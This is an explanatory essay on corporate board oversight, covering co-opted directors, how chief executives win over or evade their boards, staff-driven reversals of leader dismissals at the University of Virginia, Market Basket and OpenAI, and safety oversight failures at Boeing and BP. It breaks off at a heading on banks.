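A chief executive who can influence which independent directors join the board doesn't need fewer of them. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this influence as "co-option", the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. If six of ten directors joined under him, co-option is 0.6.

At S&P 1500 companies between 1996 and 2010, an average of 47 per cent of directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office. This share rose steadily the longer the chief executive served, as new independent directors replaced old ones. About 69 per cent of directors were independent, however long the chief executive had served, but independent directors who had joined before the chief executive held only about a third of the seats. Replacing directors usually takes years, though at OpenAI most of the directors who had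 dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 left together when he returned.

The table gives the estimated effect of raising co-option by 0.32, or about three directors on a board of ten. The last column shows whether each result held when Coles and colleagues used the 2002–2003 rules as a natural experiment.

| | With about three more co-opted directors | In the natural experiment |
|---|---|---|
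| Dismissals | The link between poor share returns and dismissal weakens by almost two-thirds | Same direction, weak evidence |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | Same direction, strong evidence |
| Investment in plant and equipment | 3% higher | Same direction, but could easily be chance |

When all of a board's directors were co-opted, meaning appointed after the chief executive took office, poor returns had almost no bearing on whether the chief executive was dismissed. However, Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as a dismissal, and some of those chief executives must have left voluntarily. Chief executives with more co-opted directors were also paid more. This did not seem to be a reward for taking more risk, because their pay was no more closely tied to the share price. Their companies also invested more, but it is unclear whether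 the extra investment was wasteful.

The rules required companies without an independent majority to appoint new independent directors, all of whom joined under the sitting chief executive. A reform meant to strengthen boards therefore made them more co-opted, and the experiment uses this increase. To separate it from the rules' other effects, Coles and colleagues used a form of difference-in-differences. The method assumes that those other effects were the same at companies that had complied all along, which is doubtful because those companies had much less to change. The resulting estimate for pay is also nearly four times the ordinary one, which is hard to believe. Co-option probably raises pay, but the evidence that it protects chief executives from dismissal is weaker, and its link to investment is only a correlation.

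Guo and Masulis found that the same rules made boards quicker to dismiss chief executives after poor results. Both findings could be true if the benefit of removing insiders from the board and its nominating committee outweighed the harm from adding co-opted directors.

### Why co-opted independent directors monitor less

The effects of co-option came mainly from directors who met the usual tests of independence, which don't cover how a director came to be on the board. Coles and colleagues cite research suggesting that chief executives favour candidates who share their views or their social circle. The exchanges' rules have reduced chief executives' role in nominations, but a chief executive still at least approves the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always elect everyone on it.

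A director may also feel that she owes the chief executive her seat, or hope that he will help her get another. *Set up for a Fall*, a study of flattery towards corporate leaders, cites research which found that managers and directors who ingratiate themselves with a chief executive are much more likely to get his recommendation for a seat on another company's board. Fama and Jensen expected the opposite, that directors would be rewarded for exercising control.

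Coles and colleagues' results hardly changed when they allowed for how long the directors had served, which suggests that the results don't arise just because new directors are too inexperienced to challenge anyone.

Companies with more directors who had hired the chief executive were quicker to replace him after poor returns, and paid him less. This may be surprising, since his failure would reflect badly on those directors. But it seems that directors who hired the chief executive are less beholden to him than those he picked himself.

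The measure is crude because it counts a director as co-opted even if a dissident shareholder forced her onto the board over the chief executive's objections. Such errors probably make the effect of genuine co-option look smaller than it is.

### Flattery and persuasion

A chief executive who can't choose his directors can still try to win them over. In *Board games*, Westphal (1998) studied what chief executives did when their boards became structurally more independent, for example by adding outside directors or appointing a separate chairman. He surveyed chief executives and outside directors at 221 large and medium-sized American companies, and combined their answers with records of each company's strategy, board and executive pay.

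Westphal found that chief executives whose boards became more independent used more persuasion and ingratiation with directors. Ingratiation includes flattering people, agreeing with them and doing them favours. These efforts offset the effect of greater independence on corporate strategy and on the chief executive's pay. This would help to explain why so many studies find that independent boards make little difference, since researchers counted outside directors but did not observe how chief executives tried to influence them. Westphal's abstract does not report how much of the effect these efforts offset, so independence may still have made some difference.

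Surveying both chief executives and directors was a good idea, because few of them will admit to flattery or to being swayed by it. But the survey can't show cause as well as a natural experiment can. Companies often change their boards when they are in trouble, and a chief executive in trouble has reason to court his directors whether or not the board has changed. Some chief executives may also get their way on strategy and pay because they are better at dealing with people.

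Ingratiation and persuasion should also be judged differently. When a more independent board forces the chief executive to explain why the company should enter a new market, it has done its job if he convinces the directors with good arguments, but not if he convinces them by praising their judgement. He gets what he wanted either way, so the two cases would be hard to distinguish in a study of outcomes.

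### Allies among the executives

The directors' other main source of information is the rest of the management team, so a chief executive who has lost friends on the board has a reason to want more friends among his executives.

Kim and Lu (2010), in *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, measured chief executives' power over their top teams after the 2002–2003 rules. For each company, they calculated the share of the four highest-paid executives below the chief executive who had been hired or promoted under him. This share naturally rises the longer he serves, so they estimated a normal share given his tenure, the other executives' tenure, and whether he came from outside the company. Their measure of his power was the difference between the actual and normal shares.

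The measure rose by a modest 23 per cent of a standard deviation at companies that had to create an independent board majority, and did not change at other companies. New executives at the affected companies were also more likely to have worked with the chief executive before. Executives left these companies no more often than elsewhere, so chief executives seem to have changed whom they replaced and with whom, but not how many.

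This natural experiment is better evidence of cause than Westphal's survey. Companies that had chosen an independent majority before the rules required one showed no such increase. Perhaps their chief executives had agreed to the change and had nothing to win back.

Kim and Lu also found signs of harm. Among the affected companies, those whose chief executive had gained more allies had a lower market value relative to their assets, and investors reacted less favourably to their acquisition announcements. But the companies chose their own executives, so this comparison doesn't prove that the allies caused the harm. Kim and Lu found that the number of allies rose only where outside pressure on managers was weak, and not at companies that faced strong competition or had a large shareholder on the board.

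### What happens to directors who back reform

If a chief executive can't win over or remove a director, other directors can still punish that director. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, studied how the corporate elite resisted pressure for reforms that would limit managers' freedom. They found that peers socially excluded directors who had supported such reforms, which they call social distancing, and that this discouraged those directors from supporting such reforms again.

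Exclusion can weaken a director even if she doesn't care about being popular. Directors learn much about the company, and about each other's doubts, outside formal meetings. If nobody talks to her between meetings, she will arrive knowing less and with fewer allies. The minutes won't record the exclusion, because nobody has to dismiss her or even disagree with her in public.

It is hard to prove that directors are excluded because they support reform. Those who push for changes may be more abrasive than their colleagues, or may sit on boards where relations have already broken down. However, the later careers of American directors who dismissed a chief executive, and of Chinese directors who dissented, also suggest that challenging management leads to exclusion.

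### Policies that exist only on paper

A chief executive can also adopt a policy the board asks for and then not carry it out, which sociologists call decoupling. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied this in share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large investors were pressing American companies to show that managers were accountable to shareholders. A buyback was a good way to show this because it paid out cash that managers might otherwise have spent on expanding the company.

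The buyback plan a board approves typically sets how many shares the company may buy and where the money will come from, but not when the company must buy them. Managers can therefore announce the plan, benefit from the rise in the share price that usually follows, and then buy a small part of the total or nothing.

Westphal and Zajac studied companies over a six-year period and found that they were less likely to carry out policies they had adopted when top executives had power over the board. Failure to carry out a policy was also more common where executives had reason to know that this was possible, from their own company's experience or from contacts at other companies.

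A company may have an honest reason for not finishing a buyback, such as running short of cash or finding a better use for it. A rising share price could also strengthen a chief executive's position while making buying back shares less attractive, so power and unfinished buybacks would be linked even if nobody meant to deceive. Intent is hard to establish because, as *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* notes, deliberately announcing a larger buyback than the company expects to make is illegal. The correlation between executives' power and unfinished buybacks makes decoupling a plausible explanation but does not prove it.

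Adopting a policy without carrying it out seems to work on investors. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined more than 400 companies over ten years and found that share prices could rise when a company adopted a long-term incentive plan for its executives, even if it never put the plan into effect. Adopting a plan also made the company less likely to introduce other reforms that would reduce the chief executive's control over the board. An unused plan can therefore be worse than no plan, because it reduces the pressure for real changes.

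Decoupling should be the easiest of these tactics for a board to stop. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the directors have ratified a decision but failed to monitor it. They don't need to understand the business to ask, a year later, how many shares the company has bought back. A deadline in the original plan would make the question harder to avoid.

### The case for a close relationship

Defenders of friendly boards would say that much of this treats ordinary cooperation as scheming. A chief executive who trusts his directors may tell them more, as in Adams and Ferreira's model, and get better advice in return. Kim and Lu accept that close ties among executives can have the same benefit and speed up decisions. Graham and colleagues suggest that chief executives hired from outside get more inside directors at first because they need people who know the company. In all these cases, a researcher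 who measures only independence could wrongly conclude that a helpful board has stopped checking management.

One way to judge this is to look at how investors react when a powerful chief executive dies unexpectedly. If he had a friendly board because he was unusually good, or if the friendly board made him better, the share price should fall. Graham and colleagues found that after such deaths, share returns were about 3 percentage points higher if the chief executive was a founder, had served for a long time or also chaired the board than if he had less power. Investors seem to have thought that these powerful chief executives had stayed too long.

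Closeness may still have helped earlier. A founder may have used his directors' advice well for 20 years before he became a problem, and investors are judging only the years he would have had left. The benefit is likely to vary between companies, since outside directors do better where the business is easy to learn about. But while the need for advice is a reason to appoint directors whom the chief executive trusts, it doesn't justify shutting out the colleague who backed a reform or ignoring a policy the board has passed.

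## What happens when a board dismisses a leader whom the staff support?

A board can still dismiss a chief executive who can't win it over, and independent boards are somewhat quicker to do so after poor results. But the dismissal doesn't always last. At the University of Virginia, the supermarket chain Market Basket and the AI developer OpenAI, employees protested and the leader was back in charge within ten weeks of being dismissed.

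### The University of Virginia, 2012

The state's governor appoints the University of Virginia's board, whose members in 2012 came mostly from business and law. Teresa Sullivan, a sociologist, had been president for less than two years when the board's head, the property developer Helen Dragas, and her deputy, Mark Kington, told her they had the votes to remove her. She agreed to resign, and the university announced her resignation on 10 June. Dragas had sounded out the members separately, so the full board had never met to discuss removing her.

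Dragas thought Sullivan was too slow to plan for falling state funding and the spread of online courses. Emails the university later released show that Dragas and Kington had sent each other newspaper articles about online teaching. Sullivan called herself an incrementalist and argued that sudden change imposed from above would drive good professors away. The board was trying to initiate strategy rather than approve or shape it, and it removed Sullivan because she wouldn't move at its pace.

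The first announcement attributed the resignation only to a philosophical difference. The faculty senate voted no confidence in the board, most of the deans called for Sullivan's return, and a large crowd protested while the board met on 18 June. That night the board chose Carl Zeithaml, dean of the university's commerce school, as interim president. (He had studied boards and strategy with Judge in 1992.) Kington resigned the next day, and Zeithaml soon stepped back. Governor Bob McDonnell then told the directors he would ask them all to resign unless they settled the matter on 26 June. That day they voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan.

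When the University of Virginia's board forced out its president, Teresa Sullivan, in 2012, few professors could have left at short notice, since universities hire slowly. William Wulf, a well-known computer scientist, did resign. The protests mattered mainly because the governor heard them, and he could replace the board. The board reinstated Sullivan, who stayed until 2018. A few days after the reinstatement, the governor reappointed Helen Dragas, the board head who had led the effort to remove her.

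### Market Basket, 2014

Market Basket had 71 stores in New England, about 25,000 employees and no union. Two branches of the Demoulas family had fought over it for decades. Arthur T. Demoulas, the chief executive, was popular with staff, who received generous bonuses and a share of the profits. His cousin Arthur S. Demoulas led the other branch, which owned 50.5 per cent of the shares and controlled the board. On 23 June 2014 the board dismissed Arthur T. and brought in two outsiders to run the company together.

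In July warehouse workers and drivers stopped supplying the stores. Fresh food ran out within days, and customers shopped elsewhere, taping the receipts to Market Basket's windows. The new managers dismissed eight of the organisers and advertised for replacements, but the stores stayed nearly empty. On 27 August Arthur T. agreed to buy out his cousin's side for more than $1.5 billion, and he went back to work.

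The majority owners supported these directors, while the boards in Virginia and at OpenAI had no such backing. That support let the directors hold out much longer, and the owners left with a large payment. But the directors could not run supermarkets without the staff who stocked the shelves.

### OpenAI's board before the dismissal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. Investors could earn profits up to a cap but had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. The directors had a safety mandate because their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) benefits humanity. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive, and they chose their own successors.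 No shareholder could remove them, so they formally had more power than the directors of almost any listed company.

OpenAI's board had nine members when Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, joined it, according to *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*. Three left in 2023, and the remaining directors did not replace them. That left three outside directors: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. The three insiders were Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors could dismiss Altman only if an insider joined them.

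Toner complained mostly about the information the board received. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said that the directors learned on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also accused him of giving them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but that after years of this the four directors who dismissed him no longer believed him.

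Helen Toner gave much the same reason in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF. She said the directors did not get the information they needed to do their job and could not do it without trust in the chief executive. She described the ChatGPT release as a sign of how quickly AI companies make decisions under competitive pressure, which is a milder charge than deceit.

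The conflict reached a crisis in October 2023. Executives complained to the board about Altman and, Quartz reports, said they did not believe he could or would change. Toner had co-written a paper that praised a competitor, Anthropic, for delaying its chatbot. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Altman allegedly met directors one by one to try to get her removed and misrepresented to some what others had said.

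Sutskever cast the fourth vote. He testified in 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He compiled about seventy pages of internal messages and sent them to other directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. The New Yorker published these details in April 2026, and *OpenAI #16* (thezvi) summarises them.

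### Five days in November

- Friday 17 November: The board dismissed Altman on a video call at about noon in California and removed Brockman as chairman. It told Microsoft only minutes before telling the public. Its statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day.
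- Saturday 18 November: OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security. Investors pressed the board to take Altman back. He had set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and was on the phone for more than twelve hours a day.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman returned to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.
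- Monday 20 November: Staff published a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. It said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and by the evening more than 700 of roughly 770 had. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
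- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return.

*Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) reports that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Twitter executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. In return, the old directors got Altman to accept an investigation into the events, and he and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back.

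Many of the people who signed also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Few investors would have paid that price if the staff were leaving. The sale went ahead after Altman came back.

### The review and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted within their authority, that they had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or finances had not caused the dismissal. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. The directors had acted quickly, without warning important people, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer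 their concerns. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not explained how WilmerHale reached its view of Altman's conduct or shared the report inside or outside the company, according to The Decoder. Their complaint is fair, because the board that commissioned the review took office in the deal that brought Altman back, and outsiders can't check a few paragraphs of summary against 30,000 documents.

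More evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure went to trial. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her. She said he once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether his statement was true, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the directors.

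Neither witness was neutral, since Murati had founded a competing company and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. But Toner had made a similar complaint about ChatGPT two years earlier. When questioned about his honesty, Altman mostly asked for specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust, and his lawyers brought up the dismissal to attack Altman's credibility.

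### How staff can overrule a board

A board can remove a person but can't make anyone else stay. The staff used this fact differently in the three cases.

| | University of Virginia | Market Basket | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a deal or vote to bring the leader back | 16 days | 65 days | Under 5 days |
| What staff did | Protested and voted no confidence | Stopped supplying the stores | Threatened to join Microsoft together |
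| Who else put pressure on the board | The governor | Customers | Microsoft and other investors |
| What happened to those behind the dismissal | One of the two leaders resigned | The majority owners sold their shares | Three of four directors left the board |

The danger to the board depends on how much of the organisation's value would leave with the staff. Suppose that dismissing a bad chief executive would be worth G to the organisation, which is worth V in total. If a share f of that value rests on people who might leave with him, and the chance that they really will is q, then the dismissal is worthwhile only if

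G > q × f × V.

Suppose two companies are each worth $1 billion, and at each one a better chief executive would add $100 million, but there is an even chance that the current one's supporters will leave if he is dismissed. Let f be the fraction of the company's value lost if they leave. At a glassmaker, most of the value is in furnaces and contracts, so f might be 0.1. The expected loss is then $50 million, and the board should dismiss him. At an AI laboratory, f might be 0.8. The expected loss is then $400 million, so a board that cares about the company's value should keep a chief executive it knows to be bad, even though it has the same legal powers as the glassmaker's board.

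The chance q depends on what employees expect of each other. Suppose an engineer owns shares that will be worth $1 million if all her colleagues stay, nothing if they all leave, and a proportionate amount in between. If a job elsewhere is worth $300,000 more to her than her current job without the shares, she should stay as long as she expects more than 30 per cent of her colleagues to stay. Now suppose one employer offers to hire the whole staff. Because she would keep her team, this offer is worth $700,000 more to her than her current job without the shares, so she should stay only if she expects more than 70 per cent to stay.

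If 500 of 770 employees sign a letter, an employee may expect only about 35 per cent to stay. She would still stay if she had an ordinary job offer, but with the joint offer she would leave, and so would others like her, until nobody was left. Microsoft's offer therefore gave Altman somewhere to go and also made it sensible for each employee to leave if the others did.

Signing a letter also commits a person to much less than leaving does. If the board gave in, the signers would keep their jobs and shares, so even someone with no wish to work for Microsoft had good reason to sign. Toner said in The TED AI Show interview that employees were told the only alternative to Altman's immediate return was the company's destruction, and that many were afraid to oppose him. There were probably more signers than people who would have left, and perhaps more than people who admired Altman. But the directors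 could only find out by refusing, and if the threat was real, they would have lost most of the staff.

OpenAI's directors might have accepted that loss, because their duty was to the mission rather than the share price. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that a company lawyer tried to pressure Toner during the crisis with what she saw as an intimidation tactic. Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. This is right in principle, but most of the same people would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where this board would have had no authority over them. Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Staff leaving together therefore weakens a board with a safety mandate even if its directors don't care about money.

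Staff who resist a dismissal may still be right. Virginia's professors knew far more about running a university than the directors did, and their protest may have corrected a mistake. OpenAI's employees also knew their company well, but most had not seen the board's evidence, and many stood to lose a lot of money.

### Too weak or badly prepared?

OpenAI's board may have reversed its decision because it was bound to lose, or because it handled a winnable dispute badly. The directors did make serious mistakes. They gave the largest investor no time to prepare, chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back, and asked 770 people to accept the loss of a popular leader without giving an example of what he had done. Virginia's board had made similar mistakes eleven years earlier, when it skipped a proper discussion and then had trouble explaining its decision.

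Toner said in the same 2024 interview that the OpenAI directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done all he could to undermine them if he had suspected anything. His response after the dismissal makes this believable. A full inquiry of the kind WilmerHale wanted would have taken weeks, which he could have used to organise his supporters.

The directors had nothing left to hide from Altman by Friday afternoon, so secrecy doesn't explain why they said so little afterwards. They may have been protecting their sources, since Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots he used had come from Murati. If so, they should have asked her before the dismissal whether she would support them openly.

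Murati's testimony is the best evidence on both sides. She distrusted Altman and had supplied much of the case against him, so she did not need the board to tell her about his conduct. She still wanted him to remain chief executive because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". If the board couldn't keep her support, better communication alone would probably not have kept that of the other staff, who also had a share sale to protect. Yet she also said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, so a better explanation might have made some difference to her. Good preparation would probably have won the directors more time and better terms, but it probably would not have kept Altman out.

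Toner and McCauley later argued that AI companies can't govern themselves reliably under the pressure of profit. As former directors, they have an interest in blaming OpenAI's structure, and the company's later leaders have an interest in blaming the old board.

A more recent reversal, at the chipmaker Nvidia, followed a resignation rather than a dismissal. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 during an internal investigation. Five days later, the chairman said the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. The board reinstated him on 23 November, also unanimously. Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people had signed an open letter asking for his return, and that the share price rose more than 25 per cent before the market opened.

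Nvidia's board was united and had an interim chief executive from inside the company, so its reversal is some evidence that preparation is not enough. However, the directors may have changed their minds because of what they learned. They said they had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour, and that they had received information from senior levels of the US government and had concluded that his return posed no risk to national security.

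### Market Basket again

Market Basket's second dismissal of the same chief executive is a better test because it lasted despite protests. In May 2025 the board suspended Arthur T. Demoulas, two of his children and several other executives. The directors said he had resisted their oversight, including by refusing to share budgets, and was planning another stoppage, which he denied. They dismissed him in September after mediation failed. Some employees and customers protested, but the stores stayed open and stocked, and the dismissal was still in force at the end of the year.

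The board had prepared much better than in 2014. It had suspended the people most likely to organise a stoppage before one could begin, put experienced insiders in charge, and promised to keep the bonuses and profit-sharing. This supports the view that preparation matters, but the staff also had less reason to fight, because they knew the new managers and the owners said they had no plans to sell. Arthur T. was also in a weaker position because his sisters owned most of the shares and backed the board, so he could not end the dispute by buying out the other side unless they agreed to sell.

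OpenAI's directors could not easily have copied this plan. Market Basket's board could suspend a few managers and still keep its supermarkets running. At OpenAI, the people most likely to organise a walkout included senior researchers. The board needed to keep them, and suspending them would have driven them to Microsoft.

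## How have boards with safety duties fared in aviation, oil, banking and nuclear power?

Boards in dangerous industries had to oversee safety long before OpenAI's did. Most of them answer to shareholders, so they have to look after both safety and profit. Much of the evidence about them comes from lawsuits and inquiries after disasters.

### The duty of oversight

Delaware law gives directors ample protection when they approve a plan that turns out badly, but less if they never look at a danger central to the business. Directors' duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must make a good faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them.

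Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) explains in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. In both cases shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so carelessness isn't enough. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

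Shareholders also have trouble getting to court. The company suffered the loss, so the claim belongs to it, and the board normally decides whether to sue. To sue on the company's behalf without asking the board first, shareholders must give specific reasons why the directors can't judge the claim fairly, such as that most of them would probably be liable. Shareholders must do this before a trial, relying largely on whatever minutes and board papers they have obtained.

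Shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries got past a motion to dismiss in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A listeria outbreak at the company in 2015 killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. It also alleged that managers gave the directors some favourable information but left out much worse reports.

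Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had complied with food regulations. The court replied that nominal compliance did not show that the board was monitoring anything, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports. Jones Day saw no major change in the duty. The decision still requires quite little of directors. In a passage quoted by Skadden (2019), the court said the board must "try" to put a reasonable monitoring system in place, and left the design to the directors.

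A court can easily check whether a committee exists and how often it meets, but not whether its members ask good questions. Directors could therefore satisfy the law with a committee that does very little, which would be another case of decoupling.

### What Boeing's board lacked

Boeing's shareholders sued after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. The account below comes from their complaint and the documents attached to it. Zurn, the judge, had to accept the allegations as true when she decided whether the case could go ahead, and they were never tested at trial.

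Boeing's directors approved the MAX in August 2011, when the company was losing ground to Airbus. They asked about engine options, the schedule and penalties in customer contracts, but according to three people who were there, none asked whether it was safe to put larger engines on an old design. They then let the chief executive settle the final specifications without coming back to them. The new engines tended to tilt the nose up in flight, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that was known to fail.

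The board had few ways of learning about this:

- None of its five committees was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but never mentioned safety in connection with the MAX before regulators grounded it.
- The directors had no regular time for airplane safety on their agenda and often met without discussing safety at all.
- Managers did not have to report on airplane safety. The chief executive's monthly summary covered the business and its competitors.
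- Employees' concerns went to an internal review board run by middle managers, which had no link to the directors.

In the summer of 2018 an experienced manager at the MAX factory wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane. Some complaints of this kind reached senior executives, but none reached the board.

On 29 October a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that without a change to MCAS the fleet would average one fatal crash every two or three years. A week after the crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the directors that the fleet was safe. Their first call about the crash, on 23 November, was optional for them. At the two-day board meeting in December they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other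 matters. In February they decided to delay any investigation of their own. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

Wells Fargo's directors asked for a number that managers left out, whereas Boeing's directors mostly didn't ask. Muilenburg's reports were misleading, but the board's only other source was the newspapers, which he told directors were wrong.

### What the safety committee changed

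Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device maker, he had started every board meeting with product safety, before any discussion of finance. Zurn treated his emails as evidence that Boeing's directors had known what they should be doing. The inference is reasonable, but it could discourage directors from putting such suggestions in writing.

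On 4 April the board created a temporary committee on airplane safety. The committee's chairman, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director present at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions with experts. In August the board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to help it oversee design, manufacture and delivery. A safety organisation created in September gave employees' complaints a route to the directors for the first time.

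In September 2021 Zurn let the shareholders' oversight claim against the directors proceed but dismissed their claims against executives and those over Muilenburg's departure. Muilenburg had kept about $38.6 million in unvested shares when he left. Two months later the parties proposed a $237.5 million settlement (Carrier Management, 2021). Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the shareholders, calls it the largest cash settlement of a *Caremark* claim in a Delaware court.

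Insurers for Boeing's directors and executives would pay the settlement to the company, less legal fees, according to The Columbian. Boeing had estimated its costs from the MAX at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion for litigation, so the settlement covered about 1 per cent of the total.

Boeing also had to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep the chief executive and chairman roles separate. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* describes a third reform, a five-year ombudsperson programme for employees with safety concerns. The ombudsperson reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, who is an executive. Reporting to the board's committee would have been safer, since managers had kept earlier complaints from the directors.

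The new arrangements did not prevent another serious failure. On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines MAX about six minutes after take-off, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that four bolts were missing. Workers had opened the plug at the factory the previous September without the required paperwork, so nobody inspected it after they closed it. The investigators blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and found that the company's safety management system had been inadequate for two years before the accident.

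An expert panel ordered by Congress reached similar conclusions after more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in February 2024, describes a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Staff doubted that they could report problems openly without retaliation.

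By then the Aerospace Safety Committee had existed for more than four years, and its job explicitly included manufacturing. Fortune (2024) reported that Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, opposed re-electing the committee's head, David Joyce. Glass Lewis also opposed re-electing the chief executive, David Calhoun, but shareholders kept him on the board, according to Fox Business' *Boeing re-elects outgoing CEO as search for replacement continues*.

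The committee may have prevented other accidents that nobody will ever hear about, but it evidently didn't learn enough about what was happening in the factory, or didn't get managers to fix it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reports that investigators thought Boeing and the FAA had improved training and processes since the blowout. The investigators still recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's commercial airplane business, even though the earlier panel had just done so.

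### BP's refineries and its oil wells

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. At the urging of a federal safety agency, the company appointed an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries.

The Baker panel's report (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. BP's managers had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, though a refinery can go years without a serious injury and still be close to an explosion. The panel also criticised BP's directors for not ensuring that management ran an effective process safety system.

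BP's board had a committee for safety, ethics and the environment. On the panel's advice, the board also appointed an independent expert to check progress at the American refineries for five years and report to the directors. This gave them a source of information outside management, but progress was slow. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a record fine of about $87 million, saying that BP had failed to correct hazards at Texas City.

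On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven people died and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Earlier that day, visiting executives had congratulated the crew on seven years without a serious injury. In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission that investigated the disaster blamed management failures at BP and two of its contractors.

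A committee of BP's board was responsible for safety throughout the company, but the independent expert covered only the refineries. Directors who had learned in 2007 that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions should have asked whether the same was true of drilling. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster eventually cost BP more than $60 billion, far more than it could have saved on the well.

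### Risk managers and shareholder-friendly banks

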